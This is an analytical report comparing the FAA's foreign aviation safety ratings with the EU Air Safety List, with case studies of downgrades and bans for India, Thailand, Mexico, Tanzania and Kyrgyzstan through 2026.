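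The FAA also expected the airlines to help. An airline that cannot expand loses money and may press its government to fix the regulator. The government may find its national airline harder to ignore than a foreign agency.

There is also a safety argument, although the FAA does not make it in these policies. An airline that already serves the United States has a record there, and American inspectors can check its aircraft when they land. For a new service, the FAA would have to rely much more on the home regulator, which it has just found inadequate.

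Even so, letting existing flights continue is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. If the authority is not inspecting its airlines, passengers on old routes are no better protected than those on new ones, and the old routes usually carry more people. Category 2 therefore stops the risk from growing but leaves most of it in place. If a country makes no lasting progress, the FAA can recommend that the Department of Transportation review every permission held by that country's airlines.

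Airlines object that the freeze is too harsh. One airline president told Levere that it punished the airlines and that the authorities would have acted without it. Bob Booth, an aviation specialist, proposed also freezing US airlines' flights to Category 2 countries so that US airlines would gain no advantage. At the time, Continental was about to start flying from Newark to Lima, while Peru's airlines could not launch competing services. Broderick rejected the proposal, which would have removed one reason to suspect the FAA's motives but would also have restricted airlines whose regulator nobody was questioning.

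### From three grades to two

Until 1994 the FAA kept its results private and relied on quiet diplomacy. It then began publishing them using three grades, which it reduced to two in 2000. In 2024 it proposed adding a mark to the higher grade.

| Period | Grades | Effect on a country's own aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | I, acceptable | May start and expand services |
| | II, conditional | Existing services only |
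| | III, unacceptable | No services |
| Since 2000 | 1 | May start and expand services |
| | 2 | Existing services only |
| Proposed in 2024 | 1* | No new restriction during a reassessment |

Under the old scale, the FAA normally put a deficient country in Category II if one of its airlines was already flying to the United States, and in Category III if none was. Two equally weak regulators could therefore get different grades. The FAA merged the two categories because people wrongly believed that Category II countries were closer to meeting the standards than Category III countries.

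The merger made the grade less misleading, because a traveller could now tell whether the authority met the standards without mistaking the existence of a flight for evidence of better oversight.

But the FAA also no longer had a public label for a country that was correcting its failures. On the FAA list of April 2025, four of the 84 entries were in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states that share one authority. The list does not distinguish an authority nearly ready for reassessment from one that has stopped trying to improve. The FAA could have solved the original problem by keeping a middle grade and assigning it strictly by the quality of oversight.

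A two-grade scale also leaves no way to record doubt about a country that still passes. ICAO had a significant safety concern about Ecuador open at the end of 2024, yet four months later the FAA had Ecuador in Category 1. Both results could be correct, because ICAO may have cleared the concern by then or raised it about something the FAA does not assess. Having only two grades probably also makes officials more reluctant to move a country from one to the other.

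The FAA presents the rise in passing grades as evidence that the programme works. Two-thirds of the first authorities it assessed were deficient, while in 2022 about 90 per cent of graded countries were in Category 1. Many regulators probably improved, since several did so directly after talks with the FAA. But the two figures cover different groups of countries. The FAA now removes inactive countries from the list, and a country whose regulator is sure to fail has little reason to apply, so some of the weakest regulators are never graded.

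### Freezing services before the verdict

In September 2022, the FAA tried to close the gap between suspecting that a regulator falls short and deciding whether to downgrade it. Until then, limits on the country's airlines began only after a reassessment was complete, according to Aviation Week (2024). According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, an undated reference entry, services are instead held at existing levels during the consultations that follow a visit. The entry may describe practice in the 1990s, when countries in those consultations had a separate grade.

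Under the 2022 policy, the FAA could first raise its concerns informally and give the authority a chance to resolve them. If it then notified the authority of a reassessment, it would impose restrictions before any visit. It would cap the country's flights to the United States, and the use of US airlines' codes on its airlines' flights, at current levels. It would also stop accepting the authority's approvals and certifications under the two countries' aviation safety agreement.

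| While the FAA reassesses a Category 1 country | Before September 2022 and since August 2024 | 2022 policy | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flights and routes | Allowed | Frozen | Allowed |
| US airline codes | Allowed | Frozen at current levels | Allowed |
| Other approvals under a safety agreement | Accepted | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Mark on the public list | None | None | Asterisk |

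The FAA gave two main reasons for the freeze: added safety for travellers and "freedom from external pressures to delay safety oversight responsibilities". The second reason makes sense because, without a freeze, the country and its airlines would benefit from every month the final decision was delayed, whereas a freeze gives them a reason to want the FAA to finish.

The policy also closed a loophole that the FAA did not mention. Category 2 protects existing services, so an airline that expects a downgrade has a reason to open routes during the assessment, because they will then count as existing services. A freeze on notice caps services before the downgrade. An early freeze would matter even more for approvals that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight AI models.

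In August 2024 the FAA suspended the policy and returned to the 2013 rules. It said only that it had received "inquiries and questions" that called for a reassessment and an opportunity for public comment, since it had adopted the 2022 changes without one. It did not describe the objections in either of the notices it published that day. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General had opened a review in January 2024, which was still under way that autumn. The office was uncertain how the changes affected the FAA's ability to verify that foreign authorities still met the standards.

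The strongest objection is probably that a freeze punishes airlines before the FAA has found anything wrong. Had a freeze applied throughout India's last assessment, Indian airlines would have been unable to add US flights for about 18 months, even though the FAA ultimately confirmed that their regulator met the standards.

The policy was also unclear about when the freeze began. In one passage it followed notification of a concern and of a reassessment, but in another the FAA linked its purpose to the period after an "informal notification". If an informal warning could start the freeze, an authority would have good reason to avoid frank conversations with the FAA. Refusing the authority's other approvals could also harm firms with no connection to the problem, since a shortage of airline inspectors is weak evidence of problems among the officials who certify aircraft parts. Cozen O'Connor's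 *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022) listed both restrictions as consequences of notifying the authority, with no finding needed.

These objections seem stronger against a freeze of unlimited length than against the idea of a freeze. The FAA could have limited the freeze to new flights and ended it automatically if it had not decided within, say, six months. Airlines would then have known their maximum cost, and the FAA would have had a deadline of its own.

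### The proposed asterisk

The replacement proposal has no automatic freeze, so a country's airlines could continue to expand during a reassessment. Once the FAA had officially notified a country of a reassessment because of possible failures, it would list the country as "Category 1*". It would remove the asterisk when it confirmed Category 1 or imposed Category 2. The asterisk would not mean that the FAA had found a safety risk.

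An asterisk would be less disruptive than a freeze, so the FAA could use it early, and it would give travellers and other regulators information that the list now lacks. Its effect would depend entirely on how they reacted. When the FAA first published its grades in 1994, even a trade publication reported them as a list of countries with unsafe airlines. An asterisk could therefore drive customers away from a good airline without preventing a bad one from opening a route.

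The proposal would also let a country stay on the list for only two years, instead of four, after its airlines stop serving the US market. The FAA proposed this because its information becomes unreliable without regular safety contact. So the agency accepts that an old grade can mislead, but it would set an expiry period only for inactive countries.

The FAA accepted comments until 16 September 2024 and does not appear to have adopted the proposal since. Its April 2025 list had no asterisks, and Hindustan Times still described a two-rating system in October 2026. That month, adn Noticias' *México mantiene Categoría 1 en seguridad aérea tras auditoria de EUA* (2026) reported that Mexican airlines could still open new US routes, although the FAA had given the country 21 findings to correct and had not yet made a final decision.

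### Acting at once on a known danger

Although there is no automatic freeze, the FAA does not have to wait for the full procedure when it knows of a danger. In both the 2022 policy and the 2024 proposal, it kept the power to change a country's category immediately if the available safety information justified it. It can also limit an airline's flights or code-shares, or informally alert the country's regulator so that the regulator can act first.

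This power weakens the case for freezing every country under reassessment, because the FAA can still restrict the worst cases quickly. The power is much less useful when a regulator has begun to decline but nobody has yet identified an unsafe airline or a specific failure. The FAA then has grounds for a visit but perhaps not for an immediate downgrade, and under current rules the country's airlines can keep adding flights until the FAA decides.

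## Three downgrades step by step: India, Thailand and Mexico

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, kept its Category 1 rating for more than four years after the FAA first doubted that it had enough inspectors. The downgrade came in January 2014 and lasted 14 months. Mexico's most recent downgrade lasted almost 28 months, and Thailand's lasted more than nine years. All three governments faced the same FAA rules, so the differences in length probably came from the problems at each regulator and how badly each government wanted the higher grade back.

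### India: warned in 2009, downgraded in 2014

ICAO audited India in October 2006 and recorded 70 findings and recommendations. The FAA followed with its own audit, according to a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. In 2009 the FAA questioned whether the Directorate had enough qualified inspectors to oversee the airlines. India narrowly avoided a downgrade by announcing it would recruit many more safety staff, according to the aviation lawyers Huttler, Mullick and colleagues. The FAA reviewed the Directorate again in July 2010 and confirmed Category 1, according to another Lok Sabha answer.

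Several of the new posts stayed vacant, and the Directorate made up for the shortage with inspectors on loan from the airlines. This kept inspections going, but some of those inspectors could presumably expect to return to jobs in the industry they were checking.

In December 2012 ICAO audited India again and raised two significant safety concerns, in aircraft operations and airworthiness. It cleared both after a visit in August 2013. Some accounts, including the US Department of Transportation's announcement of India's later upgrade, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015), describe the 2012 audit as the FAA's. That seems to be a mistake, because the FAA's own 2014 release attributed the audit to ICAO, according to HeraldNet's *FAA cuts India air safety rating for lax standards*.

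The FAA audited the Directorate in September 2013 and recorded 31 findings. It returned in December and closed 24 of them, leaving seven, according to a third Lok Sabha answer. Wings (2014), an aviation magazine, noted that the newspaper Mint had reported on 15 November that a downgrade was imminent, so the government had about eleven weeks of public warning. In that time it created 75 inspector posts, but the Directorate had not filled any of them when the FAA moved India to Category 2 on 31 January 2014. An official told AIN (2014), an aviation news service, that experienced inspectors were scarce.

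### Why the FAA acted after ICAO had cleared India

A country that relied only on ICAO's red flags would have considered India's problems fixed from August 2013. Five months later, the FAA announced that India did not meet ICAO's own standards. Both findings can be right, because ICAO's team checked whether India had removed two specific dangers, while the FAA examined all eight critical elements. The FAA's main complaint was a shortage of full-time flight inspectors. A regulator can correct a bad approval in a few weeks and still have too few staff to prevent another.

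ETV Bharat reports that ICAO's concerns led the FAA to question the Directorate's oversight and then to audit it. By the time ICAO cleared those concerns, the FAA had its own doubts to settle.

India's record probably counted too. It had kept Category 1 in 2009 by promising to recruit staff, and in January 2014 it again offered the FAA new posts that were still unfilled. The FAA called the new posts an important step but downgraded India anyway.

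The aviation minister, Ajit Singh, thought this unfair. According to Arab News, he said the FAA should have judged "the situation now", not the one its team had found in September. He told reporters that only two of the 31 issues remained unresolved, according to Insurance Journal (2014). The figure of seven in the Lok Sabha answer refers to findings the FAA had not closed, so the minister may have counted as resolved some that India considered fixed but the FAA had not yet verified.

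His objection is weaker because the FAA did consider what happened after September. Its team went back in December, accepted most of the corrections and met Indian officials again in the week of the decision. The inspector shortage, which the FAA had raised in 2009, was still there in January. For another regulator deciding whether to accept Indian certificates, ICAO's clearance of a concern shows only that one problem has been resolved.

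### What India lost and how it recovered

Jet Airways shares fell 3.7 per cent on the day, while the Mumbai market rose slightly, according to The Star (2014). United Airlines and American Airlines ended their code-share agreements with Jet. In *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight*, the aviation consultancy CAPA named Jet as the airline most affected. AIN's *FAA Restores India's Safety Ranking* (2015), published when the restrictions ended, named Air India instead. Air India had joined Star Alliance, a global airline partnership, but could not share codes with the alliance's American members. The two judgements fit different times, since Jet lost existing agreements, whereas Air India spent months unable to use new ones.

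AIN also wrote that Indian carriers suffered no financial loss. This is plausible for their existing flights, which continued. But the main cost of a freeze is income the airline never earns, which does not appear as a loss in its accounts. Huttler and colleagues expected delays to Air India's plan to put new Boeing aircraft on its New York, Newark and Chicago routes. They also warned of more expensive insurance and leasing, but gave no figures. Extra checks at US airports kept Indian aircraft on the ground longer, according to Majumder in *US aviation watchdog likely to maintain highest safety rating for India*. The downgrade also led Singapore to inspect Indian airlines' aircraft more often.

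The government had expected to settle everything by March 2014. It hired 18 flight operations inspectors on one-year contracts while it recruited for the 75 permanent posts, but civil service hiring rules slowed the recruitment. The FAA did not carry out its reassessment until 8–12 December 2014, when it raised 12 new findings. The Indian Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Monthly Summary for the Month of March, 2015* (2015) lists their main subjects, including the unfinished hiring of inspectors, their training on some types of aircraft, and the Directorate's checks on foreign maintenance firms.

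Firstpost reported that Indian ministers expected the FAA's written report in about 65 days, a consultation within another 30 days and a decision by about March. The two sides held their final discussions on 30 and 31 March 2015, and US Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx announced Category 1 in New Delhi on 8 April, slightly later than expected.

Since the hiring was incomplete in December, India must either have finished it in less than four months or persuaded the FAA that its progress was enough. The next audit, in October 2021, suggests that the improvements lasted. The FAA raised about 35 issues, more than in 2013, but Majumder reports that they were mainly about documentation, and India kept Category 1. The number of findings is therefore a poor guide to the grade.

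### Thailand: the red flag went, the downgrade stayed

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. The country met only 21 of 100 criteria, according to *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*, a Payload Asia trade report. ICAO's audits use several hundred questions, so that figure can cover only part of the result. Thailand did not correct the problems in time, and ICAO published a red flag against it on 18 June 2015.

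Most of the findings behind the flag concerned the way Thailand certified its airlines. Correcting the procedures was not enough, because certificates already issued without proper checks prove little. Thailand therefore made its airlines go through certification again, with help from British, French, Japanese and EU experts. An ICAO team came on 20–27 September 2017 and also visited two of the recertified airlines, and ICAO removed the flag on 6 October. *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017), from the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), says that 11 airlines had new certificates by then and that others had not finished. ICAO evidently judged that the new process worked before every airline had completed it.

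The FAA had meanwhile put Thailand in Category 2 in December 2015, less than six months after the red flag. It cited a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods, according to *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025). When ICAO removed its flag in 2017, Thailand hoped for a better FAA grade by 2018, but the upgrade didn't come until 2025.

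The reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*. The FAA made its final assessment on 10–12 March 2025, and on the last day both sides signed a record stating that Thailand had resolved all the findings. The FAA announced Thailand's return to Category 1 on 22 April.

The Thai authority's dating of the 36 findings is more credible than accounts that date them to the original downgrade in 2015. The authority had to answer the findings and signed the record that closed them, and its dating fits the FAA's usual procedure. By that dating, Thailand prepared for almost nine years and then closed the findings in about four months. It would look much less capable if it had needed more than nine years to deal with one list.

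ICAO audited Thailand again in September 2025 and raised its score from 61.60 to 87.73 per cent, according to CAAT's *Thailand Annual Safety Report*. Thailand improved markedly in surveillance and the resolution of safety issues. The FAA had passed Thailand about five months earlier, when its ICAO score was still below the world average, and the new audit supported the FAA's judgement.

### A freeze on flights that did not exist

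Category 2 lets existing flights to the United States continue, but Thailand had none. Thai Airways, which had served New York and Los Angeles, had stopped flying to the United States by late 2015, around the time of the downgrade. Freezing service at its current level therefore kept Thai airlines' own aircraft out of the American market completely, which had the same effect as the FAA's old Category III.

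The downgrade also kept US airlines from putting their codes on Thai flights. This may have hurt Thai Airways more than the ban on its own flights, since code-shares would have brought it passengers from American cities it had no plans to serve.

It is hard to say how much the ban itself cost, because Thai Airways probably would not have flown to the US for most of the decade anyway. The Thaiger's *Why you still can’t get a direct flight from the US* explains that the earlier routes lost money, partly because the aircraft were inefficient over such distances. After Thai Airways entered bankruptcy protection in 2020, it gave priority to regional and European routes. In March 2026, almost a year after the grade was restored, there was still no nonstop service. CAPA's *Air Premia and Thai Airways sign interline agreement* reports that Thai Airways made an agreement that month with the South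 Korean airline Air Premia for connecting passengers.

This weakens the FAA's argument that frustrated airlines will press their governments to fix the regulator, because an airline that has just given up its American routes has little reason to do so. The ICAO flag was a bigger threat, since any ICAO member could respond to it by restricting Thai airlines. Thailand got rid of the flag in less than 28 months and the FAA's lower grade in about 112 months. The two tests were different, so the comparison cannot prove that commercial pressure explains the gap, but the gap is what one would expect if governments first fix the problems that do the most commercial damage.

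### Mexico: downgraded in 2010 and again in 2021

The FAA had already put Mexico in Category 2 once, for about four months in 2010. It began another reassessment in October 2020, finished it in February 2021 and announced the second downgrade on 25 May. It said Mexico did not meet ICAO's minimum standards in several areas. The usual Category 2 limits then applied to Mexican airlines.

In the same announcement, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021), the FAA offered the Mexican regulator, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC), expertise and resources to correct its failures. This help probably speeds up the corrections, since the FAA knows better than anyone what its own inspectors will ask for. It also means the FAA may later have to grade work done on its own advice, though ICAO's separate audits provide some check on that.

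The repair depended partly on Mexico's legislature. New aviation laws took effect on 3 May 2023, and an FAA team completed its reassessment on 2 June. The transport minister, Jorge Nuño, then claimed that Mexico was the first country to answer every question in an FAA assessment satisfactorily. Documents that El Financiero obtained through a transparency request contradicted him. The newspaper's *AFAC continúa con fallas tras auditoría de categoría aérea* (2023) reported that AFAC had answered all 316 questions, but Mexico had still failed two of the eight critical elements.

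Both failures involved medical certificates, the documents that show a pilot is fit to fly. Another Mexican body issued them, so AFAC had no legal power to suspend or revoke them, even under the new laws. The FAA's lead auditor also noted that AFAC did not conduct its own regulatory investigations after accidents and incidents. El Financiero also reported that AFAC was short of airline inspectors.

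The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, about 15 weeks after the audit. That could have been enough time to settle who may revoke a medical certificate, but it was too little to train many inspectors, so it is less surprising that staffing came up again three years later.

### Mexico in 2026: still in Category 1, but not yet through

According to La Opinión's *FAA audita a la AFAC en México, buscan mantener la Categoría 1* (2026), unnamed insiders described problems with training, money and the regulator's ability to test aviation English before the FAA team had finished its August 2026 visit to AFAC, and one said it was going worse than last time. On 14 October the FAA delivered its report, which listed 21 observations.

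La Crónica de Hoy's *México mantiene la Categoría 1 en seguridad aérea* (2026) treated this as a pass, but Mexico was in Category 1 that day only because the FAA had not finished its review. The report was preliminary, and Mexico had 90 days to respond, according to Infobae's *México tiene 90 días para atender observaciones de auditoría de la FAA* (2026).

By early December the transport ministry was citing 19 observations instead of 21. The FAA may have dropped two, or officials may have changed how they count. Mexico was due to submit its response on 16 December. According to Infobae's *México reconoce observaciones “sensibles” hechas por la FAA al sector aeronáutico* (2026), the ministry is keeping the details confidential and says the United States asked it to, although Mexico published preliminary findings in earlier audits. The minister, Jesús Esteva, did name budget, staff and training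 as the most sensitive subjects. According to Infobae, earlier audits found the same weaknesses.

These subjects make the small number of findings less reassuring. India lost its grade in 2014 because it lacked inspectors, although only seven findings were still open, and it kept its grade in 2021 after about 35 findings. Mexico's position seems closer to India's in 2014.

AFAC's funding is also uncertain. The draft budget for 2027 gave it 175.5 million pesos, 73.3 per cent less than in 2026, according to Infobae's *Aviación mexicana enfrenta el reto de solventar las observaciones* (2026). The government has since promised up to 1,400 million, more than twice the 2026 budget, but the finance ministry will release the full sum only as AFAC hires people. Esteva has spoken of 865 million for now. Releasing the money this way keeps the treasury from paying for empty posts, but for the FAA, funding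 that depends on future hiring is weak evidence, much like India's 75 vacancies.

The remedy the government has described in most detail may also fail to address the problem. It plans to hire 500 air traffic controllers over the next few years, and La Razón's *FAA dará en febrero resultados de auditoría* (2026) reports pay rises of 5 to 20 per cent to stop trained staff from leaving. Mexico needs controllers, some of whom work shifts of up to 17 hours. But controllers do not inspect airlines, so hiring them would probably do little to close a finding about AFAC's inspectors.

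Mexican airlines are trying to add US routes in the meantime. In October 2026 the US Department of Transportation lifted restrictions it had imposed because Mexico had broken the two countries' air services agreement, a dispute separate from the safety grade. Viva has since applied for 11 new US routes and Aeroméxico for four. Any routes that start before a downgrade could continue after it.

The earlier dispute also gives a rough idea of how much more a ban on existing flights hurts than a freeze on new ones. The United States cancelled 11 Mexican routes in late October 2025, and international flights at Mexico City's Felipe Ángeles airport fell from 319 in October to 233 in November, according to Noroeste's *EU concluye evaluación de seguridad aérea de México*. A new Category 2 rating would not cause such a sudden drop, because the harm would come from routes that airlines never opened.

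Ricardo Dueñas, who runs the airport operator OMA, said in November that communication between the two governments had improved and that he expected Mexico to keep its grade, according to Boursorama's *Le Mexique devrait conserver sa note de sécurité aérienne américaine*. He may be right, but his company earns money from the flights that a downgrade would limit, and he did not conduct the assessment.

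### India in 2026: waiting for a verdict

The FAA assessed India on 16–20 November 2026 and briefed the Directorate's senior officials on the last day. The outcome is at least a few months away. Tripathi's *DGCA finds ‘serious findings in top airlines’ during audit* reports that the Directorate had audited IndiGo, Air India, Akasa Air and SpiceJet in August and found serious problems at major airlines.

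Those findings could help or harm India's case. They show that the Directorate can find faults in the country's largest airlines and is willing to record them, which is part of surveillance. But the FAA will also want to see that the airlines corrected the faults and that the Directorate acted if they did not. The Directorate had asked the airlines to respond and said it might act if their responses were unsatisfactory. If it let the matter drop, it would fail at the last critical element, the resolution of safety issues.

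A downgrade would fall mainly on Air India, which is the only Indian airline with direct flights to the United States.

### How long each stage took

Once a reassessment was under way, the FAA took a similar amount of time to restore each country's grade. India waited four months from the start of the December 2014 visit, Thailand about five months from the start of its reassessment, and Mexico three and a half months from the end of the June 2023 audit. Each country spent most of its time in Category 2 before the reassessment, with India there for ten months, Mexico for about two years and Thailand for almost nine years. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for the FAA to schedule a team, but most of it was probably spent fixing the problems or delaying the start of that work.

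| | India | Thailand | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | FAA doubts about inspector numbers, 2009 | ICAO audit, January 2015 | Four-month downgrade, 2010 |
| ICAO safety concerns | December 2012 to August 2013 | 18 June 2015 to 6 October 2017 | No part in the 2021 announcement |
| FAA assessment before the downgrade | September and December 2013 | 2015 | October 2020 to February 2021 |
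| Category 2 | 31 January 2014 | December 2015 | 25 May 2021 |
| Main findings | Too few full-time flight inspectors | Too few technical officers; hazardous goods certification | Several areas; in 2023 still no power over medical certificates |
| Main repairs | 75 new posts, 18 temporary inspectors | Recertification of airlines, revised regulations | New aviation laws, FAA technical help |
| FAA reassessment | 8–12 December 2014, 12 findings | From November 2024, 36 findings | Ended 2 June 2023, two elements failed |
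| Category 1 restored | 8 April 2015 | 22 April 2025 | 14 September 2023 |
| Time in Category 2 | 14 months | About 112 months | Almost 28 months |
| Commercial cost | Jet lost US code-shares; Air India could not start any | No US flights or code-shares, though earlier routes had lost money | No new US routes; existing code-shares ended |
| Latest review | FAA, November 2026, result pending | ICAO, September 2025, 87.73% | FAA, August 2026, result due February 2027 |

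## Banning every airline a weak regulator has certified: the EU Air Safety List

When the FAA puts a country in Category 2, the country's airlines keep the flights they already operate to the United States. The European Union (EU) can stop existing flights as well. If it concludes that a regulator cannot oversee its airlines, it can ban every airline the regulator has certified, including some that have never flown to Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has published these bans in the EU Air Safety List since 2006.

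### The criteria for a ban

The rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005). Its annex, which the Commission rewrote in 2023, sets out "common criteria" for a ban. The Commission considers three kinds of evidence:

- serious safety faults at the airline, which may come to light in an accident, in another country's ban or in ramp inspections (checks on foreign aircraft while they are parked at a European airport);
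- the airline's failure to correct its faults, for example when it answers questions late or offers a weak plan;
- the regulator's failure to make airlines correct their faults, because it will not cooperate or cannot enforce the standards.

The European Commission can ban an airline for that airline's own faults alone. It can ban all of a country's airlines when the country's authorities cannot meet their international oversight obligations, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2023). To judge a regulator, it looks at ICAO's audits and the corrections that followed them. It also considers whether another state has refused or revoked permission for any of the regulator's airlines, and whether the regulator has certified airlines that have their main place of business in another country.

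The Commission decides each case on its merits, so no particular score or number of unsafe airlines triggers a country-wide ban. Two Iraqi airlines are on the list, Iraqi Airways since 2015 and Fly Baghdad since 2023, but the Commission has not banned Iraq's other airlines. In Tanzania, it banned one airline and, six months later, all of them.

The Commission also uses its own judgment when considering ICAO's findings. At the end of 2024, ICAO had open safety concerns about Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Ecuador and Liberia, among others. In June 2026, the EU's list covered all airlines from the DRC and Liberia but none from Bhutan or Ecuador. ICAO may have closed some of those concerns by then, or the Commission may have judged them differently. This discretion lets the Commission weigh evidence that a percentage would miss, but makes it hard for a regulator to tell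 how close it is to a ban.

### From evidence to a ban

The steps below come from the regulation and from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/660* (2023), which fills in the procedure.

1. Evidence. National authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) send the Commission any relevant information. The Commission has to check at least every three months whether the list needs changing.
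2. Consultation. Where this is feasible, the Commission, EASA and the member states talk to the foreign regulator together, by letter or during a visit.
3. Disclosure. The Commission tells the airline the main facts against it, and the airline has 10 working days to comment in writing.
4. Hearing. The airline can ask to present its case to the EU Air Safety Committee, which consists of experts from the member states. Its regulator can help it do so.
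5. Decision. The Commission adopts the update and publishes it immediately. Each member state then enforces the bans on its own territory.

Before the June 2026 update, EASA gave the committee its analysis of ramp inspections, and the Commission reported on consultations with Algeria, Angola, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Libya. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law, reproduces the opening of the update, which also names countries whose safety the committee discussed. Some of them, such as Egypt, Kenya and Uzbekistan, had no airlines on the list. Readers can therefore see which countries the committee is watching, much as travellers would with the FAA's proposed asterisk. Few travellers will read the legal text, but a foreign regulator's staff could.

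Under the urgent procedure, the Commission can impose a provisional ban much faster, and without first disclosing its evidence, if an airline's flights are clearly likely to pose a serious risk and national measures have not dealt with it. The Commission must take the case to the committee within 10 working days and then confirm, change, extend or revoke the ban. A member state can also close its own territory to an airline at once when an unforeseen safety problem arises. It must then ask the Commission to update the list.

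The 10-day review is a safeguard that the FAA's 2022 freeze lacked. An airline under an urgent EU ban knows when officials must next justify the ban, although they may then extend it. But the Commission needs evidence of a serious risk to impose an urgent ban, so the procedure, like the FAA's power to act at once, does little about a regulator whose oversight is only beginning to decline.

### The list in 2026

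The Commission published the list's 48th update on 8 June 2026. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) gives these figures:

| Group | Airlines |
|---|---|
| Certified in 16 countries with inadequate oversight | 126 |
| Certified in Russia | 22 |
| Banned individually | 6 |
| Total banned | 154 |
| Allowed to fly to the EU only with certain aircraft types | 2 |

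Twelve of the 16 countries are in Africa. The others are Afghanistan, Armenia, Nepal and Suriname (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*). In November 2026, KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) still counted 154 banned airlines and described only the June changes. The June list therefore seems to have been in force then, though the Commission also updated the list in December 2024 and December 2025.

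The total of 126 airlines is a poor measure of how many regulators are failing. Tanzania alone accounts for 34 of them. Liberia and Sierra Leone account for none because the list names no individual airlines from either country (Eze, 2026, *European Union Maintains Aviation Safety Restrictions on 12 African Countries*), although any airline they certify is also banned.

The total number of banned airlines also changes a lot when one country joins or leaves the list. It rose from 129 in December 2024 to 169 by September 2025, after the Commission added Tanzania and Suriname. It then fell to 154, which matches the removal of 16 Kyrgyz airlines and the addition of one Algerian airline. Over the same period, the number of countries with inadequate oversight rose only from 15 to 16.

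### Permission before the first flight

A non-EU airline that is not on the list still needs a safety authorisation from EASA, called a Third Country Operator authorisation, before it can start commercial flights to the EU. EASA assesses the airline when it applies and monitors it afterwards. It can refuse, suspend or revoke the authorisation on safety grounds.

The list and the authorisation were separate until the 2023 changes linked them. A 2019 evaluation of the regulation had found that they needed to fit together better, according to the European Commission's *Delegation of power under Regulation 2111/2005* (2025). EASA's refusals of authorisation now explicitly count as evidence for a ban.

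Air Tanzania, the country's national airline, was one of the first affected. EASA refused its application because of safety concerns, and in December 2024 the Commission put it on the list, as AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024) reported. In June 2025 the Commission extended the ban to all Tanzanian airlines, citing operational and regulatory failings. Air Tanzania's application had given EASA a close look at an airline that Tanzania's regulator considered fit to fly. The refusal was a good reason to examine that regulator, though it could not prove that the regulator was failing.

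Air Tanzania had no authorisation, so it should not have been flying its own aircraft to the EU before the ban. The aviation blog Gate Checked's (2026) claim that the ban forced the airline to end its EU routes is therefore doubtful. The listing would have added a public warning and a ban on flying over the EU.

If the Commission takes a year to list an unsafe airline that already flies to Europe, passengers carry the risk for that year. A year's delay in EASA's authorisation instead loses the airline business, because it cannot fly to Europe until EASA approves it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight AI model after release, so a late ban would achieve very little, while a late authorisation would at least leave the decision on release open.

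The price is extra work, since EASA has to do some of the examining that accepting foreign approvals is meant to save.

### Kyrgyzstan: twenty years on the list

The EU's ban on Kyrgyzstan's airlines took effect on 15 October 2006, a month after European experts visited the country's regulator from 10 to 15 September. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026), the experts found that the regulator lacked the capacity to enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main place of business elsewhere, and a regulator can hardly oversee an airline whose managers, aircraft and maintenance are in another country.

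The final stage of removal took about eight months:

- In October 2025 the Kyrgyz regulator held a technical meeting with the Commission.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 it reassessed every airline, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to eight.
- In February it sent evidence on its revised aviation law and its new certification rules.
- From 23 to 27 March an EU team checked how the new rules worked in practice and visited two airlines.
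- From 19 to 21 May the Air Safety Committee met in Brussels. Kyrgyzstan had by then closed 19 of the team's 23 observations and seven of its 12 recommendations.
- In June the Commission removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list.

ch-aviation (2026), an aviation news service, gives a slightly different count, with five certificates suspended and seven left. On either count, the regulator took many of its own airlines out of business before the EU trusted it. This was probably the most convincing part of its case, since a new law costs a regulator little and closing airlines makes enemies.

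It took twenty years partly because a ban has no expiry date and the EU has no deadline for reassessing a banned country. The country has to give the Commission evidence of lasting corrections, properly documented recertification of its airlines, and effective surveillance by its regulator. Under the regulation, only the Commission or a member state can start an update to the list, so a banned country has to persuade one of them to act.

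The country's own motives probably mattered more. Airlines that used Kyrgyz certificates without basing themselves in the country had nothing to gain from a stricter regulator, but the state did once it wanted to fly to Europe itself. In March 2026 the state company Airports of Kyrgyzstan agreed to buy two Airbus A321s for Asman Airlines, which it owns, and its chairman has named Germany as the first European destination. bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies* (2026) describes Asman as two years old. The timing does not prove the airline's plans drove the reform, but Thailand followed a similar pattern, with little visible progress for years and then a quick finish.

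The Commission may also have been slow or cautious. The EU banned Armenia's airlines in 2020. Armenia was still working through its corrections in June 2025, according to Europalov, and remained on the list a year later.

The Commission has rather little evidence that Kyrgyzstan's improvement will last. The regulator had finished reassessing the country's airlines only weeks before the EU team arrived, and the team still found inconsistent staff training, poor document control and weaknesses in some aircraft checks. The Commission will therefore require a report before each committee meeting, and member states are to give Kyrgyz aircraft priority in ramp inspections. Those inspections will produce little evidence at first, because few Kyrgyz aircraft will be landing in Europe.

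However, taking Kyrgyzstan off the list by mistake would be less dangerous than it looks, because every Kyrgyz airline still needs EASA's authorisation. With this second check, the EU can take the risk of lifting a country-wide ban before a regulator has corrected everything.

### How the ban compares with the FAA's freeze

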